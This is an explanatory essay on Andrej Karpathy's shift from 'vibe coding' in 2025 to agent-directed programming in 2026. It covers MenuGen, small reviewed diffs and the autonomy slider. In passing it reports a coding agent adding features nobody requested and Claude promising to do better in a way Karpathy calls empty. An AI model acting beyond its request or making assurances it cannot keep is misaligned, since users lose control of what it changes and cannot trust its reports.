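# Karpathy on AI-assisted programming, from vibe coding in February 2025 to agentic engineering in March 2026

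## Karpathy and the state of AI-assisted programming in early 2025

In February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and teacher, coined the term "vibe coding" for building software by prompting a large language model (LLM) and accepting its code without reading it. An LLM is a neural network trained on text that produces text, including code, in reply to a prompt. In March 2026, Karpathy said in a podcast interview that he had typed no code since December and spent his days directing AI systems that typed it for him. The posts, talks and small programs he released in the thirteen months between show how a very experienced programmer changed the way he works and how closely he checks code he did not write.

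Karpathy outlines most of his career on his website. He did his doctorate at Stanford from 2011 to 2015, working on neural networks for images and language. He designed the university's first deep learning course, which grew from 150 students in 2015 to 750 in 2017. He was a founding member of OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, and worked there as a research scientist until 2017. He then spent five years as director of AI at Tesla, where he led the computer vision team for Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He returned to OpenAI in 2023, left in 2024, and that July announced Eureka Labs, a company that planned to pair human-designed courses with AI teaching assistants.

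Karpathy announced his move to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, on 19 May 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), he joined the team that runs the first and largest stage of Claude's training, and was to help start a group that uses Claude to speed up research on that stage. He made his main statements on programming earlier, when he worked independently. He praised Anthropic's products in that period, and his vibe coding post named one of its models, as Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member and inventor of ‘vibe coding,’ defects to Anthropic*. He wrote that post as a customer, fifteen months before he joined the company.

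Programmers listen to Karpathy partly because many of them learned from him. His YouTube lectures explain neural networks from the basics, and he likes to publish programs short enough to read in full. One of these, llm.c, could train a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2 model in 90 minutes with about 4,000 lines of code. Roytburg put his following on X at nearly 2 million. Simon Willison, a programmer who has collected and dated dozens of Karpathy's statements on a weblog, credited him with "an ear for fresh terminology".

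Karpathy is not a typical user of these tools. Someone who could have written the program himself can spot a bad suggestion and take over when the LLM gets stuck. Tim O'Reilly, the technology publisher, said more generally in *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding*, in Communications of the ACM, that the more people know about a field, the more they get out of these tools.

### Three ways to program with AI

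Take a small job. A web page has a sidebar, and its owner wants half as much empty space, or padding, around the sidebar's text. A style sheet, which is a file of layout rules, controls the padding. The finished change might look like this:

```
 .sidebar {
-  padding: 32px;
+  padding: 16px;
 }
```

Programmers call such a list of added and removed lines a diff. The minus sign marks the old line and the plus sign marks its replacement. On a team, the author would normally put the diff into a pull request for review before anyone merges it into the shared code base. Karpathy was already handing diffs to an LLM in August 2024. Willison described a command Karpathy had written that sent his pending changes to a model, got back a one-line description, and let him accept, edit, regenerate or cancel it.

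With autocomplete, the programmer does most of the work. He opens the style sheet, finds the sidebar's rule and starts typing the new value. The tool suggests the rest of the line, and he presses a key to accept it or keeps typing. The suggestion appears where he is already looking, so reading it takes almost no effort. Most early coding assistants worked like this, including GitHub Copilot, which GitHub and OpenAI launched in 2021.

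This kind of tool also had the best evidence behind it. Communications of the ACM reported on controlled trials with about 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, in which a random subset got access to Copilot's completions. Developers with the tool finished over 25% more tasks. Less experienced developers finished 27% to 39% more, and senior developers 8% to 13% more. These figures don't measure the quality of the code.

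Prompting goes a step further by having the LLM write a change that the programmer describes in words. In a chat window such as ChatGPT's, the programmer pastes in the style sheet, asks for half the padding, and copies the answer back into his file. In *How I Use LLMs*, a video from early 2025, Karpathy said he avoided this for professional work because ChatGPT had access to too little of the project. He used Cursor, a code editor with built-in LLMs and access to all the files on his computer. There the programmer still has to find the sidebar's rule himself, but he can then highlight it, type the request beside it, and get the LLM's change as a red and green diff, which he accepts or rejects with a keystroke.

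A coding agent is an LLM run in a loop with tools, so that it can edit files, run programs, read the results and try again. The owner of a web page can ask it to halve the sidebar's padding without knowing that a style sheet exists. The agent searches the project for the sidebar, opens the likely file, edits the line and perhaps runs the site to check that it still loads. If it gets an error message, it uses that message in its next attempt. The owner sees the result at the end, and may or may not look at the diff.

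Karpathy demonstrated this in the same video with Composer, the part of Cursor that works across many files. He had it build a tic-tac-toe game, then asked for confetti when a player wins. Composer installed a confetti library and updated the game. It also highlighted the winning squares and downloaded a victory sound, which weren't in the request as he described it. These additions were harmless in a toy game, but they show that an agent's diff can contain decisions nobody asked for.

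The boundaries between the three are soft, because by 2025 a single product could offer all of them. In *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk from June 2025, Karpathy described an "autonomy slider" in Cursor. At one end, the user presses Tab to complete a line. The next settings let the LLM change a selected chunk of code, then a whole file, then anything in the repository (the project's complete set of files). The slides that Latent Space published label that last setting "agent mode". The slider limits how much the LLM may change at once, but the user still decides whether to read the result. A user can let an agent edit the whole repository and then read every line of the diff, or accept a one-line change without looking at it. Vibe coding, in Karpathy's original sense, is defined by not reading the code, so it is possible at more than one setting.

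The word "agent" is also ambiguous. In October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy why he expected a decade of agents when others were talking about the year of agents. In his reply, Karpathy used the word to mean something close to an employee or intern, able to learn on the job and remember what people told it. Willison noted that this was much more demanding than his own definition, under which coding agents that ran tools in a loop had already arrived. Both could be right, since they were using different definitions. Willison's looser definition is the relevant one for judging how Karpathy wrote code.

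### Code quality and oversight

"Good code" can mean at least three things, and the sidebar is enough to separate them.

Correctness is whether the code does what it should, which here means halving the sidebar's padding and changing nothing else. This is easier to get wrong than it looks. If the sidebar shares its padding value with other parts of the page, an agent might halve that value and shrink the padding in those parts too.

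Security is whether the code resists attack. A padding change can hardly affect it. But if the sidebar also shows the logged-in customer's account details, a careless edit to the code that fetches them could let one customer see another's, and the page would look normal to anyone who tested it with a single account.

Maintainability is whether people can understand the code and change it later. An LLM might leave the sidebar's old padding rule in place and add a second rule further down the file that overrides it. The sidebar looks right, but someone who later edits the first rule will see no effect and have to search for the cause. Willison thought vibe coding failed on maintainability. In March 2025 he argued that engineers spend most of their time evolving existing systems, so it is crucial that they understand the underlying code.

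A programmer who says his code "works" is claiming only that it is correct in the cases he tried. Karpathy himself distinguished between working code and well-written code in an April 2026 talk. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes him on agent-written code full of copy-paste and brittle abstractions: "it works, but it's just really gross."

Oversight is what a person does to control code that an AI system wrote, and it also takes three forms. The most direct is reading the diff. A reader who knows style sheets would catch both the duplicate rule and the edit to the shared value, but longer diffs take more effort to read, and an agent can produce a long one in seconds.

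The person can also test the site's behaviour by reloading the page and looking at it, or by running automated tests after every change. Testing scales better than reading the code because a computer can repeat it. But it finds only the faults that someone thought to test for, and it would miss the duplicate rule.

In the last form, the person sets a goal and some limits before the agent starts. The goal might be to halve the sidebar's padding, and the limits might be to edit only one file and to stop if a test fails. These limits can still apply while the person is away from the desk, but they cover only the mistakes the person foresaw. If the goal is vague, the agent can also follow its literal wording without doing what the person intended.

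People combine these. Someone who stops reading diffs may be writing better tests and tighter instructions instead, or may have stopped checking. "I no longer read the code" describes both, so the difference matters when interpreting Karpathy's statements.

### The statements and their dates

Karpathy describes his own programming in several kinds of source. The most systematic is *LLM Coding Notes* (Karpathy, 2026), which he posted as one long text on X in January 2026. He also wrote a post about a sudden improvement in coding agents, which he dates to December 2025. That post was out by 25 February, the date of gu-log's blog commentary on it, *Programming is Becoming Unrecognizable* (2026). The podcast interview about his life without typing came out on 20 March, according to Fortune (2026). His April talk, available as the edited transcript *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, restates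 what he had already said, so it adds no independent support.

| Date | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Post on X | The term "vibe coding" |
| Early 2025 | Video | His everyday tools, including Cursor |
| 23 March 2025 | Reply on X | How rarely he vibe codes all the way |
| April to August 2025 | Blog and posts on X | MenuGen, an app that illustrates restaurant menus; closer supervision of code that mattered |
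| June 2025 | Talk | The autonomy slider and the need for human checking |
| 13 October 2025 | Released code | Nanochat, a small ChatGPT-style system of about 8,000 lines |
| October 2025 | Interview with Patel | Why agents were little help with nanochat |
| 26 January 2026 | Post on X | His switch from mostly manual coding to mostly agents |
| February 2026 | Post on X | "Agentic engineering", professional work in which agents write the code under a person's direction |
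| By 25 February 2026 | Post on X | The December 2025 shift in what agents could do |
| March 2026 | Released code | Autoresearch, in which an agent ran experiments unattended |
| 20 March 2026 | Podcast interview | No typed code since December |
| April 2026 (later restatement) | Talk | Vibe coding compared with agentic engineering |

Nearly all of this is Karpathy's own testimony. Anyone can download nanochat and judge the code, but an outsider cannot tell from the finished files how many lines he read or what he threw away. His projects are also mostly weekend apps, teaching code and experiments with small models, and most of them are new and under his own control. His experience is therefore weak evidence about a job like maintaining a twenty-year-old payment system with thirty colleagues.

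In the January notes, Karpathy estimated that his work was 80% manual coding with autocomplete and 20% agents in November 2025, and 80% agents and 20% edits and touch-ups in December. Fortune reported the same reversal from the March interview, but both accounts rely on Karpathy's own estimate. The percentages are round, and they could refer to lines of code, tasks or hours. Those measures would give very different results for a programmer who pauses to read a long diff.

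## The February 2025 post that named vibe coding

Karpathy named vibe coding in one short post on X. O'Toole (2025) recorded its timestamp as 2 February 2025 in *Word*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Some accounts give 6 February, the day Willison (2025) copied the text to his weblog. In *Vibe coding*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) counted 185 words in the post and noted that earlier philosophies of programming, such as Donald Knuth's literate programming, came with a book. Karpathy later called the post a "shower of thoughts tweet" in his review of 2025, which a weblog copied as *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026).

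### What Karpathy described

Karpathy defined vibe coding in the opening sentence as programming in which you give in to the vibes, embrace exponentials and forget "that the code even exists". He didn't explain "exponentials", but he probably meant the fast improvement of LLMs, since he then said they were "getting too good". Someone who really forgets the code can judge a program only by running it.

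Karpathy used Cursor's Composer with Sonnet, one of Anthropic's Claude models. Composer works across many files, so a single approval may cover changes in places the programmer never thought about. He dictated his requests through SuperWhisper, a speech-to-text program, and said he barely touched the keyboard. Describing a result aloud is easier than dictating file names and exact values, so a dictated request probably leaves more decisions to the LLM.

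The sidebar example comes from this post, in which Karpathy listed halving the padding among "the dumbest things" he asked for and said he was "too lazy to find it". He could have made the change by hand and could check it by glancing at the page, so the request saved him some effort at little risk.

He gave up much more with the next habit: "I 'Accept All' always, I don't read the diffs anymore." Accept All keeps every change the LLM proposed. "Anymore" implies he used to read the diffs. Without reading them, he would miss faults that show only in the code, such as the duplicate padding rule.

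When the program produced an error message, Karpathy pasted it into Composer "with no comment", and that usually fixed the problem. He added no diagnosis, so his experience as a programmer played no part in the repair. A coding agent can do this step itself. Error messages work as automatic tests, but only for faults the computer can detect. A sidebar with the wrong padding, for example, produces no error message.

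Karpathy admitted that the code was hard to maintain, since it grew beyond his "usual comprehension" and he would have had to "really read through it for a while". He could still have understood it by spending the time, an option that someone who can't program doesn't have.

When the LLM couldn't fix a bug, Karpathy worked around it or asked for "random changes until it goes away". Asking for random changes is the riskiest habit in the post for correctness. A random change can hide a symptom without fixing the cause, or break a feature he isn't looking at, and he can't tell which has happened if he doesn't read the code.

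This leaves very little oversight. Karpathy looked at the running program, but he mentioned no automated tests and no limits on what the LLM could touch. His main safeguard was therefore choosing a project whose failure would do almost no harm. He wrote that the method was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". If he is going to throw the code away, nobody has to maintain it, and if he is the only user, a bug mostly hurts him. He also wrote that "it mostly works", but that claim is only about correctness, and he didn't mention security.

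### Whether he recommended it for professional software

Many readers took the post as advice for companies. In a March 2025 Fortune article, *Silicon Valley CEO says ‘vibe coding’ lets 10 engineers do the work*, Fore (2025) attributed to Karpathy the view that "traditional coding is out, and vibes are in". Fore quoted only the post's opening sentence and left out its mention of weekend projects. He then quoted Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, on companies of ten vibe coders doing work that once took 50 or 100 engineers. In Y Combinator's video *vibe coding is the future*, the hosts read out the same opening sentence and went straight on to a survey of the founders they had funded.

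Tan also said that a quarter of Y Combinator's current start-ups had used LLMs to write 95% of their code. The founders may have read that code, so the figure is not evidence that they were vibe coding in Karpathy's sense.

The post's wording gives little support to the idea that Karpathy meant vibe coding for professional work. Only the opening sentence, the one people quote, addresses a general "you". In the rest, he mostly describes his own habits, and he offers only faint praise, calling the approach "not too bad" and "quite amusing". *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper on handing scientific work to LLMs in a similar way, says he was explicit that he meant throwaway prototypes.

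Karpathy said the method was tolerable for throwaway projects, but he didn't warn anyone against using it elsewhere. A reader who had just seen "embrace exponentials" could reasonably expect that limit to move as the models improved. Karpathy's retrospective a year later, reproduced in gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026), supports this reading, since he attributed the restriction to how weak LLMs had been at the time.

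Within weeks, some programmers objected to using vibe coding professionally. The weblog page *Vibe Coding* (2025) collected several of their comments, including Colin Devroe's advice not to hire anyone who thinks vibe coding is a good idea for "production level products" (software that customers depend on). Devroe was responding to a claim made by other people, not by Karpathy.

### How the meaning widened

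Willison tried to settle the definition early. In *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (2025), published on 19 March, he defined vibe coding as "building software with an LLM without reviewing the code it writes". By this definition, a programmer who has reviewed, tested and understood all the code isn't vibe coding, even if an LLM wrote every line. Willison called that using the LLM as "a typing assistant". *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, credits him with drawing the boundary most precisely.

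Willison's own rule for production code was that he wouldn't add any to a project unless he could explain to somebody else exactly what it did. But he liked vibe coding, and had published more than 80 experiments built that way. He thought it helped experienced programmers learn what LLMs can do, and let everyone else build small tools for themselves. He advised beginners to keep the stakes low, take care with passwords and private data, and watch out for services that charge by use. Earlier in March, he had warned that a good enough prototype often comes under pressure to go into production. This makes it hard to limit vibe coding to "throwaway" projects, because people may decide to keep the code after they have chosen not to read it.

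Someone who builds a payment system without reading its code is still vibe coding by Willison's definition, even though he advises against it.

Kevin Roose of the New York Times, whose article O'Toole excerpted, stretched the term in late February 2025 to cover apps he had made without being able to write a line of code. One suggested what to pack for his son's school lunch based on the contents of his fridge. These were low-stakes personal tools, much like Karpathy's weekend projects. But while Karpathy chose not to read the code, Roose couldn't have checked it or taken over from the LLM.

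Steve Yegge, a programmer and author, deliberately widened the meaning of "vibe coding". He wrote in Sourcegraph's *Revenge of the junior developer* that "it's vibe coding if you didn't write it by hand". His definition covered both paying attention when writing for production and relaxing when writing a prototype. He expected the narrower meaning, which he called the "turn your brain off" version, to survive for prototypes and fun projects.

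By 23 March Willison felt he was losing the argument over what "vibe coding" meant. Willison (2025) took the title *Semantic Diffusion* from a phrase the software engineer Martin Fowler coined in 2006 for how a term loses its meaning as it spreads to people who haven't followed its original definition. Willison complained more sharply in *Two publishers and three authors fail to understand what “vibe coding” means* (2025), which criticised two forthcoming books with "vibe coding" in their titles. Yegge and Gene Kim had subtitled theirs "Building Production-Grade Software With GenAI, Chat, Agents, and Beyond". Addy Osmani's was about professional engineers, and by September it had been retitled *Beyond Vibe Coding*. Osmani (2026) later made much the same complaint as Willison in *Agentic Engineering*, calling vibe coding a "suitcase term" that people used for anything from a weekend hack to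 disciplined engineering.

Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google Brain scientist, disliked the name itself. He told a conference in May 2025 that it misled people into thinking engineers just "go with the vibes", according to Slashdot's *Andrew Ng Says Vibe Coding is a Bad Name*. Ng called coding with AI "a deeply intellectual exercise" and said a day of it left him exhausted. He was talking about engineers who think hard about their work, which Willison would not have called vibe coding, so the two agreed that the name didn't suit professional work. Ng had no objection to LLMs writing the code. He told a later conference "Don't code by hand", according to ITPro's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng thinks everyone should learn programming*.

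In November 2025 Collins Dictionary made "vibe coding" its word of the year. Its lexicographers had seen use of the term surge since February in their collection of 24 billion words, according to The Independent's *What does vibe coding mean?*. Collins described it as software development that "turns natural language into computer code using AI", as quoted in The Jordan Times' *'Vibe coding' named word of the year by Collins dictionary*. That description covers any prompting of an LLM for code, whether or not the person reads the code.

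Collins was following usage, which had split. *Good Vibrations?* (2025), a study of interviews and social media posts, quotes one person who defined vibe coding as generating code from natural language and another who defined it as not caring what the code looks like. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, treats it as a spectrum of oversight and calls Karpathy's version the "stricter form". As a result, someone who hears "I vibe coded it" can no longer tell whether anyone checked the code.

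Sarkar and Drosos studied programmers who described their own sessions as vibe coding. They searched YouTube and Twitch in March and early April 2025 and analysed five videos, about eight and a half hours in all. These programmers skimmed the generated code, tested the application and made some edits by hand. They built up trust through repeated checks instead of accepting everything. But Sarkar and Drosos had deliberately favoured serious projects over toy ones, and everyone in the sample could program. The study is therefore of little use for understanding throwaway weekend projects, but it is better evidence that, within two months of the post, some programmers were using the name for work they checked.

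In *Vibe Coding* (May 2026), Fowler returned to the term's narrow meaning, which he defined as building an application by prompting an LLM, trying the result and prompting for changes, "without looking at any of the code that the LLM generates". He took "forget that the code even exists" as the key phrase of Karpathy's post. Karpathy had described an expert's habit, but Fowler said that people with no knowledge of programming could work this way. He also replaced Karpathy's limit of "throwaway weekend projects" with disposable software for the author or a few close collaborators who accept the risks. Fowler's limit is more useful because a program written in a weekend can still end up with thousands of users.

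Fowler also described risks that Karpathy had left out. Vibe-coded applications can expose private data or login credentials and can contain errors that the user never notices. He added that badly structured code is hard even for an LLM to change, which weakens the argument that nobody needs to read code that an LLM will maintain. Fowler uses the term "agentic programming" for work in which programmers have an LLM write the code but review it and care about its structure.

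Willison found it hard to maintain his own distinction. Two weeks before Fowler's definition appeared, he admitted in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (2026) that he no longer reviewed every line his agents wrote, even for production. He compared this to using a service built by another team at a large company without reading its code, but said that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has no reputation to protect as a team does. He worried that each success would make him more likely to trust an agent at the wrong moment. The unread parts of that code meet his 2025 definition of vibe coding. Yet Willison hadn't forgotten that the code existed. He had the agent add tests, he knew what kinds of task it handled reliably, and he still wanted the result to be good. Karpathy's post combined not reading code with not caring about it, but a programmer can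 do the first without the second.

### Karpathy's reply to Willison

Karpathy replied to Willison's article on 23 March 2025. He called it a good post and thought it would take time to settle on definitions. He said he used the term "vibe coding" when he felt like the dog in a GIF he attached. The dog wags its tail over a car engine, with the caption "I have no idea what I'm doing".

Karpathy's example was an iPhone app he had built the night before and described in a separate post, which appears in the weblog collection *Vibe Coding*. The app was in Swift, a programming language he had never used, and it was running on his phone after about an hour. He had his "hand held through the entire process" and learned some Swift.

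The dog comparison is about whether the programmer understands the code, which is slightly different from Willison's test of whether he reviewed it. Karpathy could have looked at every line of Swift and still felt like the dog. The app also differs from the sidebar, where he knew what to do but couldn't be bothered.

Karpathy then said that he rarely went "full out vibe coding". More often, he said, he still looked at the code, added complexity slowly and tried to learn how the pieces worked. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, took the reply as agreement with Willison that vibe coding suits weekend projects.

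Seven weeks earlier, Karpathy had written that he always accepted every change and no longer read diffs. He may have changed his habits since then, or exaggerated in a post written partly for fun. The simplest explanation is that "always" applied only to his weekend projects, and that he worked more carefully the rest of the time. He gave no figures in either post, so it is unclear how often he meant by "rarely".

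The reply is a better baseline for Karpathy's later statements than the February 2025 post. By his own account, he was already looking at the code in most of his work in March 2025, so the change by early 2026 was towards handing more of the work to AI. Comparing his 2026 remarks on professional oversight with the February post instead makes him seem to have gone from careless to careful.

Karpathy barely touched the keyboard on his weekend projects in February 2025, so it matters less than it sounds that he had stopped typing code by March 2026. It matters more whether he still looked at the code once agents were writing his serious projects too, and how closely, since "looking at" a diff could mean reading every line or scrolling through it.

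## MenuGen and closer supervision for code that mattered, April to August 2025

MenuGen is a web app that takes a photo of a restaurant menu and generates a picture of each dish. Karpathy started it at a vibe coding hackathon because he often got stuck on menus and had spent years googling pictures of food. In *Vibe coding MenuGen*, he called it the first app he had vibe coded from end to end. Cursor and Claude wrote all the code, and he said he basically didn't know how the app worked in the sense he was used to. Strangers could sign up and pay for it, so it was more than a throwaway weekend project.

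### The demo

Karpathy described the app to Claude 3.7 in Cursor, and it quickly wrote the front end, the part that runs in the user's browser. The page had multicoloured fonts and small animations and adapted to different screen sizes. The app had no working back end, the part that would read the menu and make the pictures. Karpathy felt 80% done at this point, but later judged he had been closer to 20%.

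The page misled him because he could see only its appearance, and looking at a program can reveal a crooked button but not a missing payment system. He didn't say what the percentages measured. In his June 2025 talk, published in full as *transcription of Andrej Karpathy*, he said the demo took a few hours and the rest took another week. If he meant time, even 20% may have been too high.

Karpathy then had the app read the menu through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs use the company's models. Claude kept writing API calls with outdated model names and formats, so he pasted in the current documentation, which solved the problem. OpenAI also limited his new account to a few requests every ten minutes, which slowed his testing.

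He signed up with Replicate, a company that runs image models, to generate the pictures. Claude's knowledge of Replicate was out of date too, as was some of Replicate's documentation. He wrote that neither he nor Claude understood the kind of data the service returned. Once he sorted this out, MenuGen worked on his laptop.

### From the laptop to paying customers

Karpathy used Vercel, a hosting company, to put the app online. The build failed over minor faults in the code, such as unused variables, which hadn't mattered on his laptop. After he fixed those, the site still didn't work. He asked Claude and ChatGPT, read the documentation and searched the web, and after an hour he realized he hadn't entered his API keys in Vercel's settings. He had rightly stored them in a file that stays out of the shared code, since anyone who gets the keys can run up his bill, so he had to add them to Vercel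 by hand. He thought an aspiring vibe coder could be stuck on this for a while. He was also surprised that Vercel had put his private, unfinished project on a public web address that was easy to guess.

Claude recommended Clerk, a login service, and then wrote about 1,000 lines of code for a version of Clerk that seemed out of date. Karpathy again pasted in documentation until the code worked. Clerk also required a web domain that he owned, so he bought menugen.app and connected it to Vercel. To let people sign in with Google, he had to create a project in Google's developer console, wait for approval and match settings across three companies' services. He thought of quitting but felt better the next morning.

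Karpathy used Stripe for payments. Its sample code was in JavaScript and his app was in TypeScript, a stricter version of JavaScript, so each snippet he pasted in caused errors. Claude fixed them after he told it a few times to "fix errors".

The most serious fault Karpathy described was in the code that gave customers their credits after they paid. Claude had written it to match the email address on the payment to the one on the account. If a customer signed in with a personal Google address but typed a work address at the checkout, Stripe would take the money and the customer would get no credits. After Karpathy pointed this out, Claude rewrote the code to send each user's unique ID with the payment, so that it would match the account whatever address the customer typed.

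Claude promised to do it correctly in future, but Karpathy knew the promise was empty. He explained why in the June talk, comparing LLMs to a colleague with amnesia. They don't build up experience from one job to the next, so the person using them has to supply it again each time.

Karpathy never added a database, so MenuGen saved nothing, and a customer who refreshed the page lost the pictures. A long menu could take so long to process that the request failed. He knew how to fix this, but it meant signing up for more services, and he left it for later. He had planned to charge 10% more than the pictures cost him, but by June, he said, the app was losing money because every new user got $5 of free credits.

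### Effort and risk

Karpathy spent most of his time on MenuGen in browser tabs and settings pages. He told the June audience that the code had been the easy part, and in a post the following March, Karpathy (2026) still called the services the hardest part "by far", meaning that they took the most effort. The code had faults too, including the outdated calls to OpenAI, Replicate and Clerk, but he could usually fix them by pasting in the right page of documentation.

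The problems that took the most effort weren't necessarily the riskiest, though. Nearly all the ones that took him hours also stopped the app from working, so he couldn't miss them. He could have missed the email fault, because if he had tested the checkout with his login address, the credits would have arrived and the code would have looked correct. He didn't explain how he caught it, but he must have read either the code or Claude's account of it, so by Willison's definition that part of MenuGen wasn't vibe coded.

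Karpathy concluded that vibe coding a full web app was "kind of messy and not a good idea for anything of actual importance". The services' documentation told a person where to click, and he wanted them to offer text commands that an LLM could run itself, which would have saved him most of the week. But doing the setup himself also taught him things that someone who leaves it to an agent might miss, such as that his private project was public.

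### A slower rhythm

Around the same time, Karpathy described how he worked on code he "actually and professionally" cared about, which he contrasted with vibe code. Grady (2025), in *Coding with LLMs*, copied the post on 2 May 2025. It set out a cycle of six steps:

1. Give the LLM everything relevant. For a small project, that can be every file.
2. Describe one small, concrete change. Ask for a few ways to make it, with the pros and cons of each, and don't ask for code yet.
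3. Pick an approach and ask for a first draft.
4. Review the draft and learn from it. Look up any unfamiliar functions in their official documentation, ask for explanations, and go back and try another approach if necessary.
5. Test.
6. Commit the change, which saves a version of the project that the programmer can return to.

He then asked the LLM what to do next and started again.

The second step differs most from vibe coding, because the programmer chooses the approach before any code exists. In the sidebar example, the LLM might list the duplicate rule and the edit to the shared value among its options, and the programmer could reject both in seconds. Someone who sees only the finished page may never learn there was a choice. Asking for options could also have exposed the email fault in MenuGen before Claude wrote the code.

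Karpathy said he kept the LLM on "a very tight leash". He compared it to an over-eager junior intern who has encyclopedic knowledge of software but "bullshits you all the time" and has little taste for good code. He wanted to be "slow, defensive, careful, paranoid". He also wanted to learn as he went instead of delegating, so he read the code to learn from it as well as to catch bugs.

The post is consistent with what Karpathy had told Willison in March, that he usually still looked at the code, and it gives more detail about how he did so. For code he cared about, he said he checked unfamiliar functions against their documentation, which takes much more work than scrolling through a diff. This is his own description of his habits, and he gave no figures for how long a cycle took or how many faults it caught.

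### Generation and verification

Karpathy turned this habit into a general argument in *Software Is Changing (Again)*, his keynote at Y Combinator's AI Startup School in San Francisco. Many in the audience were students about to enter the industry.

Karpathy described the work as a loop. The person asks for a change, the model generates it, and the person verifies that it does the correct thing, introduces no bugs and has no security problems. If the change passes, they move on to the next one; if it fails, they ask again and may end up "spinning", repeating the loop without making progress. How much gets done depends on how quickly they can complete the whole loop.

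He suggested two ways to speed it up. One is to make verification easier. Reading plain text takes effort, so he preferred visual displays such as Cursor's coloured diffs. The other is to keep the AI "on the leash" by making smaller, more precise requests. A vague request is more likely to produce something the person has to reject, so spending a few more minutes on the prompt can avoid another round of generation and checking.

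Karpathy gave a 1,000-line diff as an example of what to avoid. The model produces it almost instantly, but he still has to check it, so he is the bottleneck. If the model takes one minute to write the diff and a careful programmer reads ten lines a minute, the reading takes 100 minutes. Making the model ten times faster would save 54 seconds, while doubling the programmer's reading speed would save 50 minutes.

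Small diffs help because the programmer has less to reread when the model makes a mistake. Without mistakes, 20 diffs of 50 lines would contain just as much to read as one diff of 1,000. Suppose each block of 50 lines has an independent 5% chance of a serious fault, and the programmer sends back any faulty diff and reads the new version from the start. Suppose also that each prompt takes two minutes to write and the model's own time is negligible.

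| | One diff of 1,000 lines | 20 diffs of 50 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts | 2 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Reading | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Total if nothing is wrong | 102 minutes | 140 minutes |
| Chance that a diff has no serious fault | 36% | 95% |
| Average total, including rejected diffs | 285 minutes | 147 minutes |

All 20 blocks in the large diff have to be right, and the chance of that is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the programmer has to go through the diff 2.8 times on average. With small diffs, a fault adds only seven minutes.

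These numbers are invented, and sending back the whole diff is the most extreme case. A programmer who found one bad function in 1,000 lines would probably fix that function and keep the rest, which would narrow the gap. But the table leaves out missed faults, which are more likely in the 90th minute of reading than in the fourth.

The result also depends on how reliable the model is. If the model never makes mistakes, the single large diff is faster because it needs only one prompt. Under the same assumptions, the two methods take the same time when the chance of a serious fault is about 1.7% per 50 lines. Karpathy's advice to work in small steps therefore applied to the models of mid-2025, and a more reliable model could justify larger steps even for a programmer who still read every line.

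Karpathy told the audience that in his own work he was always scared of getting diffs that were too big. He said "everything is nice and great" when he was vibe coding, but an overactive agent became a problem when he was "actually trying to get work done". Vibe coding feels fast largely because it skips verification, which is otherwise the bottleneck.

### The autonomy slider

In the same talk, Karpathy introduced the "autonomy slider", which in Cursor runs from completing a line to changing anything in the repository. Each setting has its own keyboard shortcut, so a programmer can switch often. He said the user should choose the setting according to the complexity of the task. At higher settings, the model does more before the person checks its work.

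Karpathy saw the same pattern in other products. In *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, Shawn Wang (2025), who writes for the newsletter Latent Space, collected Karpathy's examples from the slides and from attendees. They included Perplexity, an AI search engine whose users can choose a quick search, "research" or "deep research", and Tesla's Autopilot, which took on more of the driving over the years. With Autopilot, the company moved the slider as its system improved. Karpathy expected software in general to go the same way and guessed that the move from left to right would take about a decade.

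He was cautious about the pace because of a car ride. In 2013 a friend took him for a drive of about half an hour around Palo Alto in a self-driving car from what is now Waymo. Nobody had to intervene, and he thought self-driving was imminent. Twelve years later, he said, companies were still working on it, and people still helped many of the cars remotely. One of his slides, as Wang recorded it, made the point that a demo only has to work once but a product has to work every time: "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()". In Python, any() returns true if at least one item in a list is true, and all() only if every item is.

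While MenuGen ran on Karpathy's laptop, it only had to handle the menus he tried, but once it was online it also had to handle very long menus and customers with two email addresses. When he wrote about it, it still failed on some long menus.

He told the founders and students to build fewer "Iron Man robots" and more "Iron Man suits". The suit in the films can fly on its own, but it mostly makes the person inside it stronger. He wanted products that did part of the work and made the result quick to check, with a slider that could move as the models improved.

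### Four kinds of help in August

Karpathy wrote again about his own habits in a post on X on 24 August 2025, the date given in Blockchain.News' *LLM-Assisted Coding* (2025). He had stopped looking for one perfect tool and was combining several. Madan's *How Andrej Karpathy’s LLM Workflow is Redefining Developer Productivity* (2025) described four layers in this workflow, mixed with general advice to readers.

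Autocomplete in Cursor made up about 75% of the help Karpathy got from LLMs. He found that typing a few lines of code or a comment in the right place was often the quickest way to tell the model what he wanted. For bigger changes, he highlighted code and asked for a modification. For larger pieces, he ran a coding agent such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex beside his editor. When everything else failed, he gave the problem to GPT-5 Pro, a slower OpenAI model. It sometimes worked for ten minutes and found a bug that he and his other tools had already been stuck on for ten minutes.

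Six months after he named vibe coding, Karpathy was getting most of his AI help from the setting where the programmer does most of the work. The 75% is his own rough estimate of the share of that help, not of the code, but it is broadly consistent with the 80% manual coding with autocomplete that he later reported for November.

He watched the agents closely. According to Madan, he advised against "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"), in which an agent carries on without asking for approval, and kept a finger near the escape key to interrupt it. He complained that agents had bad taste in code. They wrapped too much of it in error handling, built overly complicated abstractions, and copied code instead of writing one shared function. He almost always had to clean up afterwards. These flaws make a program harder to maintain but don't stop it from working, so he could point them out only because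 he was reading the code.

Karpathy was much more relaxed about code he meant to delete. To find a single bug, he might have an agent write 1,000 lines to visualise the problem, then delete the code once he had found it. In June he had given a 1,000-line diff as an example of something useless to him, but that diff was going into his repository, where he would have to maintain it and answer for its faults. The visualisation only had to point him to a bug, which he could confirm in the real code.

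### What decided how closely he checked

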